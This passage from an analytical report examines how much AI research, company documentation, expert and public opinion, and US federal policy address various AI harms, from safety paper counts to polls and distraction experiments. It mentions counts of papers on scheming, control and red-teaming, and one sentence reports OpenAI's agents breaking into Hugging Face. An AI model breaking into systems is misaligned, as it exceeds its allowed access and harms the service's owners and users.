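The three-conference count shows a much higher share of safety papers than ETO does, mostly because it includes 2025 and 2026, when its figures were highest. From 2019 to 2024, the period ETO's newest edition covers, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 concerned safety, or 1.9%, which is less than ETO's 3%.

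Different definitions explain most of the gap between 6.4% and 12% in 2025. Silva and Oduro put discrimination, privacy and misinformation in a separate ethics class, which made up another 6.0% of papers that year. Adding that to the 6.4% gives 12.4%, close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's 12%. The match is partly luck, because Chalkidis and Søgaard also count work on factual accuracy and would miss a paper on the inner workings of models if its abstract used none of their keywords.

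Comparing how different people label the same papers shows more clearly how much the counts depend on definitions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers into safety, ethics and a mixture of the two, counting robustness to unusual inputs and similar topics as safety. Silva and Oduro matched most of these papers with their own and compared the labels. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels, and classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. The broader definition can therefore more than triple the number of safety papers counted in the same set.

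The share of papers that concern safety also depends on which papers are counted. Suppose a university publishes 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on generative AI. If 12 of those 100 concern safety, and 8 of the other 900 do, safety is 12% of its generative AI research but 2% of its AI research overall. Strauss and colleagues' 12.5% is a share of generative AI research, and it covers only eleven prominent institutions.

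People can therefore truthfully say that safety makes up either 2% or 12% of AI research. Neither figure shows whether safety is neglected, because nobody knows the right share. For comparison, ETO estimates that roughly 10% of AI research has a medical application.

The growth in papers is better evidence, because all three conference counts show an increase, including the one that uses keywords. The claim that hardly anyone publishes on AI safety was true around 2020 but is now out of date.

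Much of this growth has come from researchers outside the organizations and funding programs devoted to safety. In the three-conference count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a connection to such an organization or program, compared with about 16% of the 2026 safety papers available in full. The search could have missed some connections, but the results suggest that many researchers now study safety without a specialist funder's help. This weakens the case for funding more papers of the kind conferences already accept, but not the case for funding topics those researchers avoid.

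### The harms that papers study

Silva and Oduro gave each confirmed paper one main topic, which makes it possible to compare the four kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Closest topics | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all 69,290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Labor and data work | 58 | 0.08% |
| Political | Misinformation and public discourse; surveillance and policing | 214 | 0.3% |
| Social | Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 2.6% |
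| Security | Everything in the safety class | 2,182 | 3.1% |

The paper categories only roughly match the kinds of harm. "Labor and data work" is not the same as job loss, and another 949 papers on privacy could fit under more than one kind of harm. Even so, the differences are large enough to remain if many papers were moved between categories. At these conferences, researchers published about ten times as many papers on security harms as on political ones, and the gap between security and economic harms was even larger.

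Three topics account for 72% of the papers in the safety class. Interpretability has 761 papers. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 422, and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people intend, has 398. Only 28 papers mainly concern dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems, biological risk, or control (keeping a system safe even if it is working against its operators).

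Silva and Oduro go too far in concluding that research on catastrophic risk is almost absent from the conferences. A method for reading a model's internal workings might be the best way to discover that it is deceiving people, and red-teaming can reveal that a model will help someone make a weapon. The figure of 28 also depends on how a classifier sorts the papers. In the three-conference count, which includes 2026, 101 of the 2,328 safety papers fall under the same four topics. Only 26 are on policy and governance, so technical methods dominate in both counts.

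About 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The gap is partly due to the coding rules, which did not count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as mentions of harm to people. An abstract about reducing catastrophic risk from engineered pandemics could therefore be left out of the 11%, even though such work aims to prevent deaths.

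Silva and Oduro's evidence about methods is more persuasive. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, while about 1% study people and 0.8% use evidence from systems already in use. Automated measurements are poorly suited to finding harms that depend on who uses a system and where. For example, several papers found that software for detecting toxic language is unfair to speakers of African American English. The software is a safety measure, but the papers presented its unfairness as an ethics problem.

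Their main concern is racism against Black people, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. They acknowledge that their definitions put most research on bias in the ethics class, so some of this separation results from the definitions. They therefore also looked at where research on race was published, which doesn't depend on how they defined safety. More than half of it appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. Researchers do study racial harm, but seldom at the conferences where most safety researchers publish.

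Chalkidis and Søgaard found an even larger gap. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 concerned cognitive or mental health. They found none on deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on AI, and only two on addiction. One of the two proposed a way for online services to suggest breaks to users.

The keyword search probably missed some relevant work. A paper on chatbots that flatter their users might be relevant to dependence without using words such as "addiction" or "over-reliance", and the researchers could not check thousands of papers by hand. Even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, there would be 100 in all, less than 0.6% of the total.

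Whether this is neglect depends on how serious the harms are, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study in which doctors became worse at performing colonoscopies after regular exposure to AI assistance. In a trial at Boston Consulting Group, nearly 1,000 consultants attempted data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did better but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills involved. In a four-week study of almost 1,000 ChatGPT users, those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may simply use it more.

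Many other studies rely on self-reports collected at a single point in time, so they can't separate cause from effect. Nobody yet has good figures on how common AI addiction is. These gaps and the very small number of technical papers make a reasonable case for more research, but a weaker one for any particular remedy.

### Company research and company documents

Companies publish at least as much on safety as universities do, in proportion to their total output. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among institutions by how many of its authors worked at each. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities'. In ETO's newest tables, safety is about 7% of the AI articles from Microsoft and Meta and 9% of those from IBM, compared with 3% of AI research overall.

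This counts against a simple version of the neglect claim. But both definitions include reliability, which customers pay for. A bank wants its chatbot to work when a customer misspells a word, and a paper on that problem would count toward the company's safety research.

Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing, most of which takes place before a product is released. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a group of high-risk uses and problems that includes medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

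These percentages are probably too low. To find medical papers, for instance, Strauss and colleagues searched for mentions of hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so they would have missed an abstract that mentioned only doctors and patients. The small difference between 4% and 6% is also evidence against blaming the profit motive alone, since universities don't sell chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues offer a better explanation for the universities' low figure, which is that academics can't see what happens after a model is released. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong, and they have little reason to share any that might be used against them in court. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot encourages dependence must recruit volunteers or use the few public collections of conversations. If access is the main obstacle, a bigger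 grant won't remove it, but a law that gave approved researchers access to company records might. Strauss and colleagues recommend something similar, with legal protection for companies that cooperate.

Company research also strongly influences what other people study. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. When these three companies ignore a topic, it therefore loses both their papers and the research by others that those papers would have prompted.

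Chalkidis and Søgaard also examined companies' technical reports, system cards and similar documents on seven families of models released from 2022 to 2025: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek. They searched for keywords, then read the passages to check that the words had the intended meaning. They counted a topic if a company discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to reduce it.

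Companies wrote about discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and dealt early with violent, sexual and illegal content. Factual errors were a common concern throughout. Over the last two years of the period, companies gave more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They wrote far less about the effects of their products on users' minds.

The companies' papers cover weapons, which doesn't fit the prediction that companies will neglect harms to strangers, though writing about a harm is much cheaper than preventing it. The papers don't cover dependence, which is consistent with the exception for harms that customers enjoy.

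Companies may do more than these documents show. OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example, could appear in a blog post that the search would not cover. Chalkidis and Søgaard say a full assessment would require a formal audit.

### Five explanations for the pattern

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some harms get so much more attention than others.

1. Regulation: companies deal with the harms that could lead to fines or a ban, such as discrimination and illegal content.
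2. Company incentives: people prefer products they can trust and feel comfortable using, so companies work on factual errors and offensive replies.
3. Tangibility: anyone can recognize a slur in a single reply, but dependence may develop over hundreds of conversations.
4. Ease: researchers under pressure to publish choose problems that already have datasets and tests.
5. Industry influence: companies have the computing power and hire many of the best researchers, so academics follow their lead.

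All five are plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Their counts show which topics are popular but don't measure legal risk, profit, or how hard a problem is to study.

Factual errors show how easily the list of reasons can explain almost anything. They are among the most popular topics in the field, even though Chalkidis and Søgaard say they are often hard to identify because someone has to check the facts. Based on tangibility and ease, we would expect fewer papers on them than on toxic language. Company incentives can explain their popularity, but if we can always switch to another reason when one fails, the pattern of topics can't show which reason is responsible.

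Their data come closest to testing industry influence, because they cover companies and conferences separately. The two have similar priorities, which could be because academics follow companies, companies follow academics, or both avoid problems that are hard to study.

Strauss and colleagues' results suggest companies' influence on academics has limits. Academics kept working on bias after companies had largely moved on, and the two groups wrote surprisingly few papers together. A better test would be whether new topics tend to appear first in company documents or in academic papers. Comparing academics who have industry funding with similar ones who don't would also help.

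A change in Chinese law could test whether regulation drives companies' priorities. In 2026 China announced measures on AI services that imitate people, including limits on how long someone may use them and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. If regulation does drive priorities, the documents for Qwen and DeepSeek should soon begin to cover dependence, while those for American models may not.

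What a donor should fund depends on why dependence on AI is neglected. If researchers avoid studying it because they lack data, a donor could pay for a large collection of long conversations from volunteers, which other researchers might then analyze. If companies avoid studying it because heavy users are profitable, the data would be useful mainly as evidence for a regulator. If academics lack computing power or are too close to industry, the donor might do better to fund independent laboratories than any particular topic.

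### What the counts leave out

None of these counts measures how much a paper reduces the risk of harm, and citations are a poor substitute. In ETO's earlier data, safety articles received an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, which shows that other researchers found them useful or at least felt they had to cite them. But a method can be popular with researchers without making any product safer. Silva and Oduro excluded ordinary reliability improvements from their safety class because otherwise almost any better model could look like progress on safety.

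Companies also do safety work that they never publish. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons, for example, are expensive to run, yet a count might record them as a single paper. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. A fall in published safety research could therefore mean that a company is doing less of it or that it is publishing less of what it does.

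*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But Anthropic may have done as much safety research as before while its product teams published more. The companies also have different standards for what they post, so one item from OpenAI may represent much more work than one from Anthropic.

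Safety researchers outside companies also publish many of their results as reports, preprints and blog posts, and conference counts miss most of these. The small number of conference papers on control, for instance, may reflect where specialists prefer to publish more than how many people work on the problem.

The counts are least informative about economic and political harms, because economists, lawyers and political scientists mostly publish in their own journals, which a search of machine learning conferences doesn't cover. Such a search would also miss Jones's economic calculation of how much to spend on reducing extinction risk, and much of the research on harms to cognitive and mental health. Several of the studies that Chalkidis and Søgaard use to show that these harms are serious appeared in journals of medicine, psychiatry and marketing, which their own count did not cover.

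ETO searches much more widely, but its definition leaves out most of this work. It generally excludes research on public policy and on AI's indirect effects. ETO's example of an article that would not count is one on how AI might destabilize certain governments. A better count of economic and political research might not need a new database. ETO's *Documentation* describes a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, which someone with access could search for work on jobs, surveillance or concentrated power, using definitions written for those harms.

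## Surveys and experiments on expert and public concern

Spending and paper counts show how much effort a harm receives, but whether it is neglected also depends on how bad it could be. There is no track record for AI-assisted pandemics or seizures of power, so researchers ask people for estimates. Experts on AI risk rate the risk from concentrated power about as highly as the risks from weapons and cyberattacks, though it attracts far less money. Americans worry about jobs about as much as they worry about losing control of AI, and most want more regulation. In experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about AI's present harms, but the experiments can't show whether talk of extinction takes money or legislators' time away from other harms.

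### What experts fear most

Saeri and colleagues ran their three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed every round. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For example, giving 10 points to level 1, 20 to level 2, 30 to level 3, 20 to level 4 and 20 to level 5 would produce a mean severity of 3.2 out of 5 and a 20% chance of catastrophe (level 5). The scale covered ten kinds of damage.

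| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
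| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts first assumed that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI's risks, and gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. They then assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity without new measures.

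| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

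"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" also covers accidents and systems that act against human goals, so an engineered pathogen could count under both.

Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The list includes economic, political and security harms but no social harms.

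These ratings make concentrated power look neglected compared with security harms. The intervals overlap too much to justify ranking weapons above concentrated power. Yet most of the traceable money goes to security harms, while concentrated power and several other causes together receive a much smaller sum.

Extra funding would also have to reduce the risks to be worthwhile. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. On average, though, the experts expected pragmatic efforts to cut the chance of catastrophe by 39% for power centralization, not much less than the 43% for weapons and cyberattacks. These estimates are weak evidence that work on both risks is worth funding. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, and they left "pragmatic" almost undefined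 to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

The severity scale may underrate social harms. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only 20th for severity. Publicity may have influenced experts choosing outside their own fields. But the ten kinds of damage did not include loneliness or the loss of a skill, so experts who feared those had no obvious place to record them.

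The experts rated the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated general-purpose AI developers moderately to highly vulnerable, because developers could face lawsuits, regulation and damaged reputations. They rated suppliers of computing power and data the least vulnerable. These suppliers include the big cloud companies, so some of the heaviest spenders on AI may have little exposure to its harms.

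### How far to trust the probabilities

People who study AI's risks for a living probably chose that work because they thought the risks were serious. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. Others nominated themselves or responded to outreach through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research or policy, but not a record of accurate forecasts. In earlier research, subject experts often considered extreme outcomes much more likely than skilled forecasters did.

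Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts varied by risk. About 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 80 in power centralization, but only 34 in environmental harm. If specialists tend to exaggerate the risks they study, some panels may have exaggerated more than others, so even the ranking is uncertain.

The threshold for catastrophe is also lenient. At Jones's $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, but the financial threshold is only $100 billion, a hundredth of that. An AI trading failure that cost investors $120 billion would count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died and most of the investors were rich. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of just 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

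Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the percentages as if the risks were independent, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. One event could also fall under several headings. For example, a cyberattack that shut down banks in several countries might involve dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

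Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave every risk, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Some may have given catastrophe a few points only to show that they couldn't rule it out, and a chance of one in a thousand is awkward to express on a 100-point scale. The study is therefore better evidence that experts take many different harms seriously than of how likely each harm is.

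### What the public worries about

Americans are not indifferent to AI's harms. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Surveys of the public can't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

People widely expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew found that 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% thought it would do so over the next ten years. People are less worried about their own work. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 adults, 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

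Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a September poll of 2,140 adults. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Spending records show almost the reverse order of priorities.

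Another September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

Political harms appear less often in these polls, but CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of respondents thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, the same share that thought they were trying to replace workers. Many of the same people must also have thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, since 71% said so.

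*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that only 7% thought using chatbots hurt their relationships, while 6% thought it helped. About half of the adults didn't use chatbots. The low share reporting harm could mean that such harm is still rare, or that people who depend on a chatbot don't regard it as harmful. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but people are unlikely to demand action on a harm they don't notice.

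These results count against Sacks's charge that donors manufactured public distrust of AI. The public considers protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under control, although philanthropists gave far more to AI safety than to work on jobs. According to Pew, job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021.

The timing fits Sacks's charge a little better, but not well. The share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, which gave millions of people their own reasons for concern. But in May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and advocates' warnings like this one may have contributed to the rise.

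Poll results depend heavily on question wording. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while Gallup found that 39% thought it did more harm than good. Gallup also let people answer that harm and good were equal, and 52% did. Repeating the same question is more informative than comparing different ones. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, then fell to 31% before rising to 39% a year later.

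Most people want more regulation. Annenberg found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

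Lack of familiarity doesn't explain the pessimism. Even among heavy users of AI, 34% expected its effects on the country to be negative and 23% positive, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*. The demand for regulation is harder to interpret, because people can tell a pollster that safety matters without giving anything up or changing how they vote. They might feel differently if a safety rule delayed a drug they needed or raised the price of a service they use every day.

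### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers are more optimistic about AI than the public, but they worry about many of the same harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 survey responses collected in June and July 2024 from researchers who had published AI papers. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equaled its risks, compared with 57% in an earlier survey of the British public. From a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

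O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

It is weaker evidence than they suggest. Another 4.0% named alignment and control. Together with the 3%, that is about the same share as named jobs, though some answers may fall under both headings. By the same standard, hardly any researchers would care about unemployment either. The question also covers only a person's greatest worry. Someone who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 10% chance might reasonably answer "misinformation" and still want a great deal of work to prevent extinction.

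A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts suggests that many researchers hold views of this kind. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but their own question covers only each respondent's greatest worry.

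The AI Impacts respondents broadly agreed that research to reduce AI's risks should have a higher priority. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. Funders can't tell from either result which safety research to support. Researchers may have become more worried about control since O'Donovan and colleagues finished their own survey, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two years later.

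### The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction

If attention is limited, warnings about extinction could make other harms more neglected. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

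The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender similarly argued in 2023 that people should focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, said that vague talk of extinction served as a "smokescreen" for more urgent issues, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

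The critics could mean that ordinary people will care less about present harms, that newspapers will cover them less, or that funders and officials will spend less on them. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins to support the point that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. But such coverage could be common without displacing stories about present harms. If a newspaper went from 100 stories about AI a month, 60 of them on present harms, to 300, with 120 on present harms, the share on present harms would fall from 60% to 40% while their number doubled. To show crowding out, a study of headlines would need to compare the number of stories on each harm over time, as well as their share.

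### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about ordinary people in three online experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each person took part in only one experiment. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four main groups:

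1. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential risk.
2. Another read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.
3. Another read five about AI's benefits.
4. A control group read no headlines.

The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

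The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, as intended, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase in the third experiment was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time.

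| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
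| Their impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The only significant effect in the table is evidence against the distraction claim, since the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms.

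One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment did not replicate this. Its results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but one of 0.42 points looks unlikely. The average across the two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, too small to matter much even if it were real.

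In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened. This is surprising, since extinction would presumably be worse than biased hiring software. Some people may have used the top of the scale for anything very bad, which would leave little room to show a difference.

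The researchers don't appear to have set out to defend extinction warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that welcomes the result, complains that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. The essay argues that any bias she had would have worked against that result.

The experiments measured only the immediate effect of reading five headlines, while the critics are concerned about years of news coverage. People distracted by extinction might never think about discrimination until a researcher asks them to rate it, so the question could remove the effect it is meant to measure. Rankings would reveal more because they force people to put one harm above another. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, but their main test uses ratings.

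Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this. Several of them work for organizations that try to influence public opinion on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out what persuades people. If they are right, campaigners who mainly fear extinction might do better to campaign about unemployment, which could help both causes.

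### Why budgets may behave differently

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems, a wording that allows for it happening in some cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence that such discussion doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

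People can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another, but legislators have limited time, and a day spent on extinction is not available for discrimination. Suppose a committee holds 20 days of hearings a year, all on AI's present harms, and moves eight of them to loss of control after a wave of warnings. In a survey, every member might still rate their concern about discrimination at nine out of ten, even though the time for present harms has fallen by 40%.

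The warnings could also increase the time spent on present harms. If they persuade the legislature to give AI 35 days instead of 20, and loss of control takes 12, present harms get 23 days, three more than before. Some measures help with both. A law that gave outside researchers access to AI models could help them find unfair treatment of job applicants as well as dangerous knowledge about pathogens. Whether crowding out occurs therefore depends on whether the total time grows and how much the remedies overlap.

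Spending records are limited evidence about donors. If Coefficient Giving had never worried about extinction, much of its AI money would probably have gone to its other causes, such as global health, rather than to discrimination or job loss. The foundations behind Humanity AI made their pledge more than two years after the extinction statement, so the warnings did not stop them from funding work on present harms, though they might have given more or started sooner without the warnings.

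Crowding out is more plausible for skilled people than for donations. A doctoral student who joins a well-funded group studying the inner workings of models can't spend those years studying how hiring software treats older workers. To find out how often this happens, researchers could follow applicants who narrowly won or missed AI safety fellowships and compare what they worked on afterwards. To study legislators, researchers could compare the hours committees spent on each harm before and after the 2023 statement, using other technology issues to account for the general growth of interest in AI.

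## Government documents and the harms they address

US federal documents on AI mention attacks on AI systems far more often than job loss. Hardly any deal with concentrated power, which experts on AI risk fear almost as much as weapons. The best count exaggerates some of these gaps because it leaves out laws that aren't specific to AI. It ends in January 2026, and legislators have since worked mostly on catastrophic risks and chatbots.

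### How the federal count works

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 684 federal documents from AGORA, Georgetown University's public archive of AI laws and policies. The documents include bills, statutes, regulations, executive orders and agency guidance. The last major event in each document's history, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

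A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on each of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy:

1. No coverage: the document doesn't mention the risk.
2. Minimal coverage: it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, without specific measures against it.
3. Good coverage: it sets out clear measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

A document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. One that creates an oversight board, for example, doesn't count as covering governance failure unless it explains how oversight might fail.

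Breadth of coverage is the share of all 684 documents that score 2 or 3 on a risk. Depth is the share of that group that scores 3. For example, 332 documents mention attacks on AI systems, so breadth is 49%. Of those 332, 73 set out detailed measures, so depth is 22%.

| Risk | Kind of harm | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
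| AI system security | Closest to security | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | Political | 130 | 19% | 50 | 38% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Security | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Inequality and job quality | Economic | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralization | Political | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | Economic | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |

Thirteen of the risks fit one of the four kinds of harm. On average, 91 documents mention each security risk, 71 each social risk, 64 each political risk and 26 each economic risk. The averages for documents with detailed measures are 33, 25, 21 and 3.5, respectively.

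Coverage varies widely within the groups behind these averages. Among political harms, six times as many documents mention disinformation and surveillance as mention power centralization. Among security risks, only 38 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to loss of control, which is about as many as mention inequality. Ten of those 38 set out detailed measures. So a philanthropist who funds research on loss of control could fairly say that the federal government had neglected it, even though security harms as a group get the most coverage.

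Depth is below 50% for every risk. Hung and colleagues raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk without doing anything enforceable about it. The researchers accept that a document's length can't establish whether this is happening. A short, general rule may also stay useful longer than a detailed one that prescribes the wrong safeguard.

### Concentrated power compared with weapons

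The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated weapons and cyberattacks almost exactly as severe as power centralization, and put their chances of causing a catastrophe at 21% and 18%, respectively. Federal documents mention weapons and cyberattacks 112 times and power centralization 21 times. If mentions were proportional to those chances, power centralization would have 96. Detailed measures for weapons and cyberattacks outnumber those for power centralization 48 to 1.

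The gap could be wider, because the appendix appears to have mistakenly swapped the definition of fraud with that of weapons and cyberattacks. If the classifier used the swapped definitions, the correct count for weapons and cyberattacks is 160 documents, or 23%.

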